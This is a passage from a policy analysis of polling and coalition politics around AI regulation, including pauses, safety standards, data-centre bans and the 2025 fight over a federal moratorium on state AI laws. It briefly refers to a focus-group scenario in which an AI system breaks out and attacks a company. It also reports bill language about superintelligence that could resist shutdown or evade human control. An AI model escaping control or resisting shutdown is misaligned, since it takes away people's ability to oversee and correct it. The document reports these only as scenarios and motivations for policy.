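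Perhaps most importantly, participants supported the six proposed rules in the first round, before the script introduced the incident, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The rules included government tests, a kill switch, a duty to report dangerous incidents, tighter controls on chip exports and more say for citizens over data centres. The incident later made catastrophe more believable, but none of the six rules was a pause or a ban, so we can't tell from these groups whether it would have raised support for either.

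### What an event can change

An event like the Hugging Face attack can weaken some objections to the extinction account but not others. Some people told Rethink Priorities that AI was not dangerous yet, that humans would always control it, or that it was incapable of such harm. An AI system that breaks out and attacks a company is evidence against all three claims. At most 35% of the people who disagreed with the statement gave any of these reasons, and the share is lower if some gave more than one. The 36% who thought other problems mattered more could accept every fact about the attack and still put climate change first. This would explain why a frightening event might raise belief in the danger much more than it raises AI's place on a list of issues.

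Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why stories about present harms succeed. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when reports of suicides linked to chatbots became prominent. They expected extinction risk to lack such examples, and in October 2025 it mostly did. Because the examples people can recall change over time, their ranking may be out of date. Repeating the study with the same 18 messages would test this.

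People also forget examples, and Engagious recorded its participants' reactions on the evening they heard the story. Coppock's experiments suggest that persuasion from new facts lasts longer than persuasion from a new emphasis, which is a reason to expect some of the effect to last.

The evidence that speakers matter is weaker than the contrast between the two rounds suggests. Engagious removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, so conservatives may have distrusted the company heads, or they may have wanted evidence of any kind and got it only in August. Brodeur and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a text about AI's energy use cited a scientist or the news. Hoes and Gilardi gave all their headlines the same style, so their experiments didn't test the effect of speakers. However, people may judge an executive who warns about his own product differently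 from a scientist.

Nobody has properly tested the order of the messages. Engagious's researchers put present harms first in both scripts because they expected this to make the later warnings more credible, but they had no group that heard about catastrophe first. The reverse order might work as well. Mentioning present harms could even weaken the case for worrying about extinction by reminding people of problems that seem more urgent. Many people in Rethink Priorities' survey reacted that way to a statement that mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. Engagious's script avoided that comparison by describing present harms as the early part of the same story.

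An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to one of four scripts, which put present harms first or last and use either the executives' warnings or the incident as evidence. With 2,000 participants, 500 per script, researchers could measure the effect of order on support for a policy to within about 4 points either way. It would be much harder to tell whether order matters more with the executives' warnings than with the incident. The margin of error on that comparison would be almost 9 points, and halving it would take about four times as many participants.

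## How the options offered change support for a pause, regulation or a ban

In June 2026 polling, 63% of American voters chose a halt to building more powerful AI systems when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The voters heard no new argument about AI's dangers between the two questions. None of the messages about AI harm that researchers have tested changed support for a pause by close to this 42-point difference. The largest shift was 15 points, in the Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up study, which had no control group.

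### One ban against two rivals

For *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an American research firm, polled 1,007 likely voters online, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Voters compared three approaches two at a time. Under "no regulation", the makers of AI would face no new rules, and users would be responsible for anything illegal. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The "ban" was really a pause, because it would make building systems more powerful than today's illegal "for the time being", until research proved them safe.

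| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |

These answers are consistent with each other. Standards lie between a ban and no regulation, so this calculation assumes that nobody ranks them last. It also leaves out people who weren't sure. Of every 86 people, 8 chose no regulation over standards, so about 9% like no regulation best. Similarly, 21 of every 87 chose a ban over standards, so 24% like a ban best, which leaves 67% who like standards best. Given a ban or no regulation, 79% chose the ban. Only 24% like a ban best, so the other 55% must like standards best and a ban second.

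| Order of preference | Share of people with an opinion |
|---|---|
| Standards, then a ban, then no regulation | 55% |
| A ban, then standards, then no regulation | 24% |
| Standards, then no regulation, then a ban | 12% |
| No regulation, then standards, then a ban | 9% |

The shares are rough, partly because different people were unsure about different questions, but they imply that the ban was the first choice of only about three in ten of the voters who chose it over no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the full report on the poll, similarly treats the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban.

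The claim that a majority supports a ban is therefore true if the only other choice is to do nothing, and false if a standards law is available. If a standards bill had failed in committee and only a temporary ban remained, the 63% would be the better guide to how voters would react. An AI company that feared a ban could reduce support for it by backing standards, without persuading anyone that AI was safe. Campaigners for a pause can convince voters that AI is dangerous and still lose most of them to a milder law.

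A pause could also attract more than 21% support, because the question made people choose between a halt and standards, which can go together. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, a bill announced in September 2026 would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human cognition and could resist being shut down. A poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a polling firm, found 68% support for the proposal and 25% opposition, Common Dreams reported. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. People who wanted standards could find them in the bill, and the poll offered no standards-only version.

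### Data centres with rules attached

The institute repeated the exercise for data centres. Asked to choose, 57% of voters preferred not to allow them locally, while 21% preferred to allow them with no AI-specific rules. When the second option was instead to allow them with guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the guardrails.

The 19-point fall is too large to be explained by chance. The institute split its sample for some questions, giving each half a different version, but its published results don't show which questions. Even if only half the voters answered each data-centre question, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points.

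The guardrails covered safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and retraining for workers. None of these would lower electricity bills or save water, which are common complaints about data centres. If rules about AI can win over a third of the people who would otherwise oppose a local data centre, then some of that opposition is about AI itself. However, some people may have chosen "guardrails" because the word sounded responsible, without considering which rules it included.

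The report on the poll makes regulated data centres look more popular than they are. Its figures of 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accepting a local data centre with guardrails come from a question whose only alternative was a data centre without guardrails. Anyone who wanted no data centre had to pick the guardrails or say they weren't sure. When voters could refuse the data centre, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and 54% of Republicans accepted it.

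### The pollster's interest

In *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI". It also has a sister organisation that lobbies for its policies, so it benefits from a poll in which oversight wins every comparison.

In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to ask a set of its questions again with identical wording, and the results were close. That is a reason to trust the institute's sample, which comes from people who sign up to take surveys online, but it isn't evidence that the questions are fair, because YouGov asked the same ones.

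Some of the institute's questions favour oversight. The institute says that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but the three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation don't mention any arguments, such as that regulation might slow innovation or help China. If the questions were asked in the order the institute published them, voters had also already read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and had been asked to agree that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI.

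When the institute did include critics' objections, support was usually lower, though still a majority. Government testing for national security risks had 59% support, a formal safety review 65%, and mandatory testing before release 71%. Shared safety standards with other countries had the lowest support, 55%, in a question telling voters that China might carry on without restrictions. Republicans supported those standards by only 49% to 33%. These are different policies, so the objections may not explain all of the gap, but the 78% figure seems to reflect support for standards before people hear arguments against them.

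Answers also depend on the form of the question. In another of the institute's questions, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is close to the temporary ban that only 21% chose over standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 61% of voters agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban. Some may think that AI smarter than humans is far off, while a ban would stop the next model. Some may believe companies should hold back without wanting the law to make them. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they have no alternative to compare it with.

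### What other pollsters offered

Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI show the same pattern. In September 2026, a Politico poll by Public First offered two options, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose continued development. The Quinnipiac University Poll, released two weeks later, offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. In that poll, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen "slow down" if it had been offered.

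Quinnipiac found that 77% want AI companies to stop or slow down, including 30% who want them to stop, so the same result could produce two headlines. The CBS News poll from the same month also separated slowing from stopping. The table lists the results for a halt in order of support, including two polls from 2023, by YouGov and Rethink Priorities.

| Options offered | When | For the halt | For the other answer |
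|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on stronger systems, or safety standards | June 2026 | 21% | 66% standards |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other answers | September 2026 | 30% | 47% slow down |
| Pause, or continue | September 2026 | 48% | 31% continue |
| Support, oppose or be neutral about a pause | April 2023 | 51% | 25% oppose |
| Support or oppose a pause | 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% oppose |
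| Temporary ban on stronger systems, or no regulation | June 2026 | 63% | 17% no regulation |
| Support or oppose a bill with a pause and a ban on superintelligence | September 2026 | 68% | 25% oppose |

Support for a halt is lowest when people can choose something milder and highest when they can only accept or reject it. The dates of the polls don't explain this pattern, since the highest and third-lowest figures come from the same month, and the lowest and second-highest come from the same poll.

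Support can fall from 63% to 21% without anyone changing their opinion, because the same voter can prefer a ban to nothing and prefer standards to a ban. The drop therefore doesn't show that a list of options persuades people better than a warning about extinction, since experiments on warnings measure how far opinions move. A gap between two pollsters' results may also be weak evidence of whether the public's fears have grown. If a campaign ran its advertisements between Quinnipiac's poll and Politico's, it might credit itself with an 18-point rise that came from the missing "slow down" option.

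Questions about the speed of AI development don't offer a choice of remedies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right. This poll of 2,140 adults is among the more reliable ones because the pollsters drew people at random from a panel they had recruited, instead of taking volunteers. But someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could want standards, a pause or just some restraint. Quinnipiac's 30% is less than half of 64%, so most people who think the pace is too fast probably don't want development to stop.

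Wording that makes one side sound sensible can also produce a lopsided result, since few people will say they oppose care. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development of AI to manage its risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, asked Americans about two policies. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both continuing slowly and stopping.

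Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned a drawback, but 86% still supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac has no policy to promote, and its figure is 8 points higher than the institute's for standards against no regulation. Support for mandatory standards is the most consistent finding in all of this polling, probably partly because the questions didn't say what the standards would be.

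### The pause question in 2023

YouGov tried three versions of the pause question in 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month halt, and support ranged from 58% to 61%. One version included the fact that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Another included a short statement of the case against a pause, and 60% still supported a pause.

Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 Americans a similar question. To avoid leading respondents, the researchers wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added the view of other technology leaders who disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The researchers attributed the lower support to their more balanced wording. Offering a neutral option might also explain some of it, but not the opposition, which was slightly higher than in any of YouGov's versions. The samples also differed,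 since Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific and adjusted the results statistically to match the US population.

A difference of 7 to 10 points is large compared with the effect of most messages about AI, but small compared with the effect of offering standards as an alternative. None of the four versions offered respondents an alternative to a pause, which helps explain why the results were so close.

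Results can also differ a lot when the wording hardly changes. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, like the Food and Drug Administration, by 55% to 41%. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Between the two polls, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the open letter was in the news. The polls also recruited participants differently. Any of these could explain the 15-point gap in support, so differences between polls may not come from the questions.

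### Choosing between kinds of regulation

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested which parts of a regulation people care about. They ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Before each set of three pairs, participants read a short text that gave the benefits and risks of AI equal space.

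People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose one if governments wrote the rules, and about 3 points more likely if the rules were international.

The 12-point difference understates the preference for safety when it competes directly with innovation, because it includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. In the other 57%, the difference is 12 ÷ 0.57, or about 21 points, which means people chose the safety proposal over the innovation proposal about 61% of the time. That is a clear preference, but far below Fox's eight in ten. The gap may arise because participants here had just read about AI's benefits, and because the "innovation" proposals were still regulations, not permission to rush AI development.

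The countries differed most on who should be in charge. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to firms, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Participants in five countries favoured international rules, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Americans who tell a pollster that they support shared standards with other countries may therefore not care much whether the standards are shared, as long as they exist, which matters for anyone hoping to answer the argument about China by promising an international agreement.

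In China the preference for safety was also too small to distinguish from chance. Well-off, highly educated people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, and legislators tend to come from that group. Left-right ideology made no difference, although the researchers had predicted that people on the left would be more supportive of government rules. They measured ideology by views on equality, ownership and the role of government, so the result doesn't rule out a gap between American parties.

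Every proposal in the experiment was a regulation, and participants couldn't choose a pause, a ban or no regulation. Even the less popular versions received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The results show which rules people prefer if there is to be regulation, so they are mainly useful for designing mandatory standards.

### Who supports the strongest measures

Perceived risk seems to be the main reason some people choose a ban whatever other options are available. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements about slowing AI development and three about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI.

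Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for the bans. People judged each measure separately and supported the drastic ones nearly as much as the mild ones. The figures are from 2023, but they illustrate why the institute's voters could favour a ban in one question and stop supporting it in the next.

The researchers then estimated how support varied with perceived risk and trust, controlling for age, gender, income, politics and several other factors. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing down and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Trust was less strongly related to support, but people who trusted AI technology more were less supportive of both policies. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing down but showed no clear difference in support for bans.

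Trust in government was associated with more support for both kinds of restriction, but only after the researchers controlled for other kinds of trust. Without those controls, it had almost no correlation with support for either. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and their products, and that trust is associated with less support for restrictions. A campaign that made people more trusting in general might therefore not raise support for a ban.

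The link between perceived risk and support for bans may be weaker than it looks, because some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. All four statements about risk and all three about bans expressed worry about AI, so someone who agreed with everything would seem both frightened and in favour of bans. One of the three statements on slowing down was worded the other way round, which limits this problem and may partly explain why the link with slowing down was weaker. The study also can't show that fear causes support, since people who already want a ban have a reason to rate the risks highly.

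The study also cannot separate the effects of different fears, because its risk score averaged agreement that AI was likely to cause extinction and that it might harm the participants themselves, other Americans or future generations. Extinction had the lowest average, 3.9, just below the midpoint, and harm to future generations had the highest, 5.1. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, people who thought AI might cause extinction within 50 years were more supportive of a pause, but the link with support for a federal regulator was too weak to be sure of. Like the Oxford dissertation, the poll suggests that fear of extinction matters more for a pause than for ordinary regulation.

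### Support without priority

Broad support for restricting AI doesn't mean people base their votes on it. In the same 2023 poll, 51% supported a pause, yet 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, AI ranked low among people's concerns. American voters still ranked it low in polls from the first half of 2026.

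AI looks more pressing in other measures because they don't ask people to weigh it against other issues. Registered voters told Fox News that regulating AI was urgent, but a person can call many issues urgent. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, with little difference between the parties. That is a prediction about politics rather than a statement of their own priorities, and they made it after answering half a dozen questions about AI's dangers.

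Politicians seem to have expected AI, or at least data centres, to matter to voters in the November 2026 midterms. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) lists candidates from both parties who backed limits. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked tax breaks for data centres.

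Voters then approved nearly all the local measures to limit data centres. But a ballot measure resembles a support-or-oppose poll, because people vote on a single issue that they might never have ranked highly. When they choose a senator, they weigh AI against prices, immigration and other issues, so the success of the measures is weak evidence that AI changed who won.

AI also gave voters little reason to switch parties. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but Democrats hardly benefited. Labow reports that 23% trusted Democrats more than Republicans on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. In Pennsylvania, voters angry about data centres could choose between Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor, who wanted a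 pause, and Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat whose administration had turned against "irresponsible" data centres.

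## Why alliances across frames hold or break

Polls show what individual voters would accept, but passing or stopping a law usually requires organised groups to work together. The groups that want AI restrained disagree about much else. Four theories help predict when such alliances last. Scholars developed them by studying court cases, peace activists, environmental policy and Sunday drinking laws, but all four can apply to AI.

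### Agreeing on a law without agreeing why

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that judges who disagree about morality manage to decide cases together by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling the underlying principle. If an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. One judge may think prison should deter crime and another that it should give criminals what they deserve, but both can find forty years too long for stealing a bicycle.

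In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to two loose camps of AI researchers, one working on present problems and the other on the dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas propose that the camps support the same policies for different reasons when the practical problem is urgent and nobody can settle the underlying dispute soon. Both camps would support a limit on opaque systems that steer what people see and believe, the first because companies already manipulate people this way, and the second because a future government might use such tools to impose its values permanently.

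Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle. Because the partners never examine their disagreement, they don't know which future question will end the alliance. Agreeing early on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. They consider the worst outcome to be agreement on something vague, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which ends the argument about principles without producing a rule.

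An alliance that agrees on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it can have trouble when it has to write binding rules. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against it, partly because the drafters left open why people have rights. Governments took until 1966 to turn the declaration into binding treaties, and by then they had split it in two, with civil and political rights in one treaty and economic and social rights in the other.

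In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein argues that abstract formulas such as freedom of speech help people who disagree to write a constitution together. But a constitution leaves many details to later courts, whereas a safety law has to specify which companies must run which tests. Campaigners can also walk away from a disagreement, while judges have to issue a ruling.

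### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is a close precedent for an alliance between people who fear a technology for different reasons. It demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Church groups, scientists and left-wing activists could all support this demand without agreeing on why the arms race had happened. Sociologists call this frame bridging, which means linking compatible frames whose supporters have not worked together.

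The groups still argued bitterly about what caused the nuclear threat. According to Benford and Snow, the causes proposed in Benford's study included moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international system, and the United States, the Soviet Union or both. The same list would apply to AI if China replaced the Soviet Union.

These frame disputes matter because people who blame different causes tend to favor different next steps. Someone who blamed technology for the arms race might be content with a ban on testing new weapons, while someone who blamed capitalism would expect arms companies to sell something else instead. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, describes freeze groups in Austin, Texas, that disagreed over whether to focus on underlying causes, such as the power of the weapons industry, or on the politicians and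 policies that fuelled the arms race.

The chapter also describes a California ballot measure that originally called for both a nuclear freeze and moving money from nuclear weapons programmes to "human needs". Polls showed it would fail, so the organisers removed the spending demand, and the measure passed. Some voters who wanted a freeze probably didn't want a larger welfare budget.

A demand this narrow may weaken support for further action once it is met. David Edwards, a professor of government in Austin, worried that after a partial victory people would say, "Well, we took care of that," and turn to something else (Texas Observer, 1982). A nuclear freeze would have left tens of thousands of warheads in place, and the proposal didn't specify what should follow.

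Edwards's fear was never properly tested because the freeze never took effect. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding version in 1983, but the Senate did not. President Reagan offered to negotiate deep cuts in missiles, which let him sound more ambitious than the movement, and the campaign faded after his re-election in 1984. Disputes over causes may have weakened the campaign, but opposition from a popular president is enough to explain its decline.

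### Shared beliefs and shared profits

The political scientist Paul Sabatier thought that shared beliefs hold political alliances together. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes the theory he developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith in the 1980s. In this theory, people in politics hold beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, including views on how far governments should interfere in markets. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy area, such as whether anyone should build AI more capable than people. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how often a company must report to a regulator. An advocacy coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions.

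The theory predicts that when core beliefs are in dispute, allies and opponents will stay much the same for a decade or so, and that people will give up details before core beliefs. Groups that work together without sharing core beliefs form a coalition of convenience, which *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) describes as likely to be short-lived.

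Zafonte and Sabatier's *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (2004) analysed 26 years of organisations' testimony about car pollution. The coalitions were fairly stable, even after the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the 1980 elections. But the study found little support for an idea the theory depends on, that broad beliefs last longer than narrow ones.

Political institutions also affect who works with whom. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries and found that groups relied more on like-minded partners where a bare majority can govern, and cooperated more broadly where major changes need wide agreement. The United States doesn't fit either type neatly. AI policy is a young field, and *A three-stage model of the maturation of nascent policy subsystems* (2025) notes that there is little evidence on how new policy fields divide into stable coalitions.

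The economist Bruce Yandle thought money could hold an alliance together as well as belief could. The title of his 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, refers to supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors one day a week. The two groups didn't have to like each other or even meet. Regulators were content too, because the law was easy to administer.

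Yandle argues that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses that threaten profits and jobs. A union that supports limits on replacing workers with AI fits that description, as does a large AI company that supports tests its smaller rivals can't afford. An alliance with either should last as long as the rule benefits both sides, and Yandle expects new technology or changing costs to disrupt it. An AI company that liked mandatory tests while it was ahead might want them gone once it fell behind.

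This theory is easy to apply after the fact, since somebody profits from almost any rule, but it is harder to use to predict which rules will pass. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by another former regulator, finds the pattern under several administrations, but the moral arguments that win can differ greatly between them.

### Four groups and six proposals

To see how these theories apply to AI, suppose that a group that fears human extinction, a union, an anti-capitalist group and a conservative populist group all want AI restrained. As it did in 2025, Congress is considering an override, a law that would stop states from regulating AI. The four groups could try to block the override, and they could also campaign for five laws of their own.

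| Proposal | Extinction group | Union | Anti-capitalists | Populists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the override of state AI laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory testing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pause | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on replacing workers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-centre ban | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking up firms | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The extinction group expects that a data-centre ban would send construction elsewhere and that a break-up would add companies to the race. It doesn't strongly object to limits on replacing workers, but it doesn't want to lose business supporters over them. Some of the union's members build data centres, and a pause would do nothing about the AI that already threatens the others. The union would also rather bargain with one large employer than with ten small ones. The anti-capitalists expect companies to capture the testers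 and use the certificates as advertising. The populists reject only the pause, because they think China would get ahead.

Blocking the override is the only proposal all four groups agree on. Three would support mandatory testing, and three would support limits on replacing workers, but not the same three. Every pair agrees on at least two proposals. The anti-capitalists and the populists agree on four, the most of any pair, though they want different kinds of society.

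Blocking the override is easier than proposing a law because each group only has to decide whether the override is worse than the present situation. The extinction group may hope that California will regulate the most powerful models, the union that New York will limit layoffs, and the populists that Texas will protect children. Nobody has to choose between these hopes. To propose a law, the groups need one text that all of them prefer to the present situation.

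Groups with different framings find it harder to agree on a bill as it becomes more detailed. Suppose four groups each have a 90% chance of accepting any one clause, and each decision is independent of the others. All four would accept a one-clause bill 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but they would accept every clause of a five-clause bill only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Real groups tolerate some clauses they dislike, so the actual chance of agreement would be higher, but each added clause can still give a group a reason to leave.

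American procedure also makes it easier to block a bill than to pass one, because a bill normally has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

### How an opponent splits an alliance

An alliance against an opponent's bill lasts only as long as the bill stays the same. The next table gives invented scores for how much better or worse off each group would feel under different laws, compared with today.

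| Group | Override | Testing | Limits on replacing workers | Override with testing | Testing with worker limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction group | −3 | +5 | −1 | +2 | +4 |
| Union | −4 | +1 | +5 | −3 | +6 |
| Anti-capitalists | −3 | −1 | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| Populists | −4 | +2 | +2 | −2 | +4 |

All four groups oppose the override on its own. If its sponsor adds mandatory federal testing, the extinction group gains more than it loses and changes sides. The sponsor can then let states keep their child-protection laws. If that reduces the populists' loss from −4 to −1, they have a net gain of 1 and also leave the opposition. Only the union and the anti-capitalists still oppose the override. The sponsor has conceded testing, which some AI companies may have wanted anyway, and an exemption for child-protection laws, but has kept the rest of the override.

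The extinction group's leaders might still refuse. One hypothesis in Sabatier's framework is that leaders of groups formed around a cause have less freedom to change position than leaders of groups with material interests. If the extinction group's members want a pause and see state laws as the way to get one, they may see the deal as a betrayal. On this view, the union's leaders could more easily accept an offer, such as money for retraining, because its members can see what they are getting.

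Hostility can also hold the alliance together. Sabatier's framework assumes a "devil shift", in which people exaggerate their opponents' power and malice. Groups that think the sponsor will later gut the testing rules have little reason to accept his offer. Their distrust protects them from a bad bargain but could also lead them to reject a good one.

The four groups could agree in advance on what they would accept in exchange for the override and promise not to negotiate separately. That promise depends on trust. In a systematic review of research on advocacy coalitions, Wesche et al. (2025) place trust among the foundations of effective coordination, along with beliefs and access to resources. A group that expects to need its allies again next year has the strongest reason to keep the promise.

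### Broad alliances that did pass detailed laws

Some broad alliances do agree on a policy to support. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups funded by the conservative Koch network both supported the First Step Act, which shortened some federal prison sentences and let some prisoners earn earlier release. Some supporters wanted racial justice, others lower spending or second chances for offenders. The Senate passed the bill by 87 votes to 12. The ACLU had opposed an earlier version that changed prisons but not sentencing, and supported the bill after senators added sentencing reforms.

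The ACLU's change of mind suggests that allies can support a law as a package without agreeing on every part of it. In the example, neither testing nor worker limits has the support of all four groups, but a bill that contains both leaves every group better off. The package is also easy to attack, because an opponent can offer the extinction group testing alone, from which it would gain 5 instead of 4.

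Even opponents can cooperate on details. Choi, in *Teaming Up across Political Divides*, studied public comments on greenhouse gas standards and found that polluting firms and environmental groups repeatedly worked together to improve how the rules were carried out. Because the firms had more capacity for this work, the environmental groups made concessions and the results leaned towards the firms. These groups were settling how a rule should work, which is easier than agreeing to have one. If AI testing went the same way, AI companies would have the most influence over the tests, as the anti-capitalists fear.

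Opponents' beliefs can also change. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) describes research by Pechmann and Hinkel on the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of wartime munitions dumped in German waters. Rivals there came to cooperate as old coalitions dissolved, new participants arrived and beliefs converged. Pechmann and Hinkel count short-term gain among the beliefs that shape a coalition, which brings Sabatier's theory closer to Yandle's.

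Stix and Maas's best example is the alliance of scientists and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. They credit the alliance with preparing the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The alliance's members agreed closely on concrete goals. They also wanted to limit one kind of weapon, so the detailed treaty began as something close to shared opposition to that weapon.

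According to Weible and Nohrstedt, the most important condition for rivals to start negotiating is a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present situation unacceptable and have nowhere else to pursue their aims. By contrast, allies who have just blocked an override have kept fifty state legislatures open. Each group can take its own bill to the friendliest one, which removes much of the pressure to write a law together.

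## What happened to real alliances in 2025 and 2026

The override that the four imaginary groups opposed is modelled on a real proposal. In spring 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Senators can't filibuster a budget bill, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of 100 seats. The moratorium was the top priority for big technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

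### The fight over state laws

Opponents organised late. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the budget in the House without knowing that it contained the moratorium, Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's populist movement.) Greene then warned that she would vote against the budget if the Senate kept the provision, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

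The opponents included Senator Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. They gave different reasons.

| Opponent | Reason |
|---|---|
| Angela Paxton, Republican state senator in Texas | It would undo a new Texas law protecting children |
| 17 Republican governors | States would lose the power to protect their citizens |
| Senator Maria Cantwell, Democrat | States need laws against robocalls and deepfakes |
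| Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican | Big Tech could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" |
| Steve Bannon | Technology companies shouldn't go a decade without rules |

The Markup (2025) reported that a few Republican senators also argued that the moratorium would endanger jobs. None of these reasons is about extinction, and some of the opponents liked AI. Paxton wanted Texas to regulate it lightly, and the governors' letter endorsed Trump's vision of American "AI dominance". Money may also have mattered. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, explains that a later version tied $42 billion in broadband funding to states' agreement not to enforce their AI laws, a condition that a governor could oppose without any view on AI.

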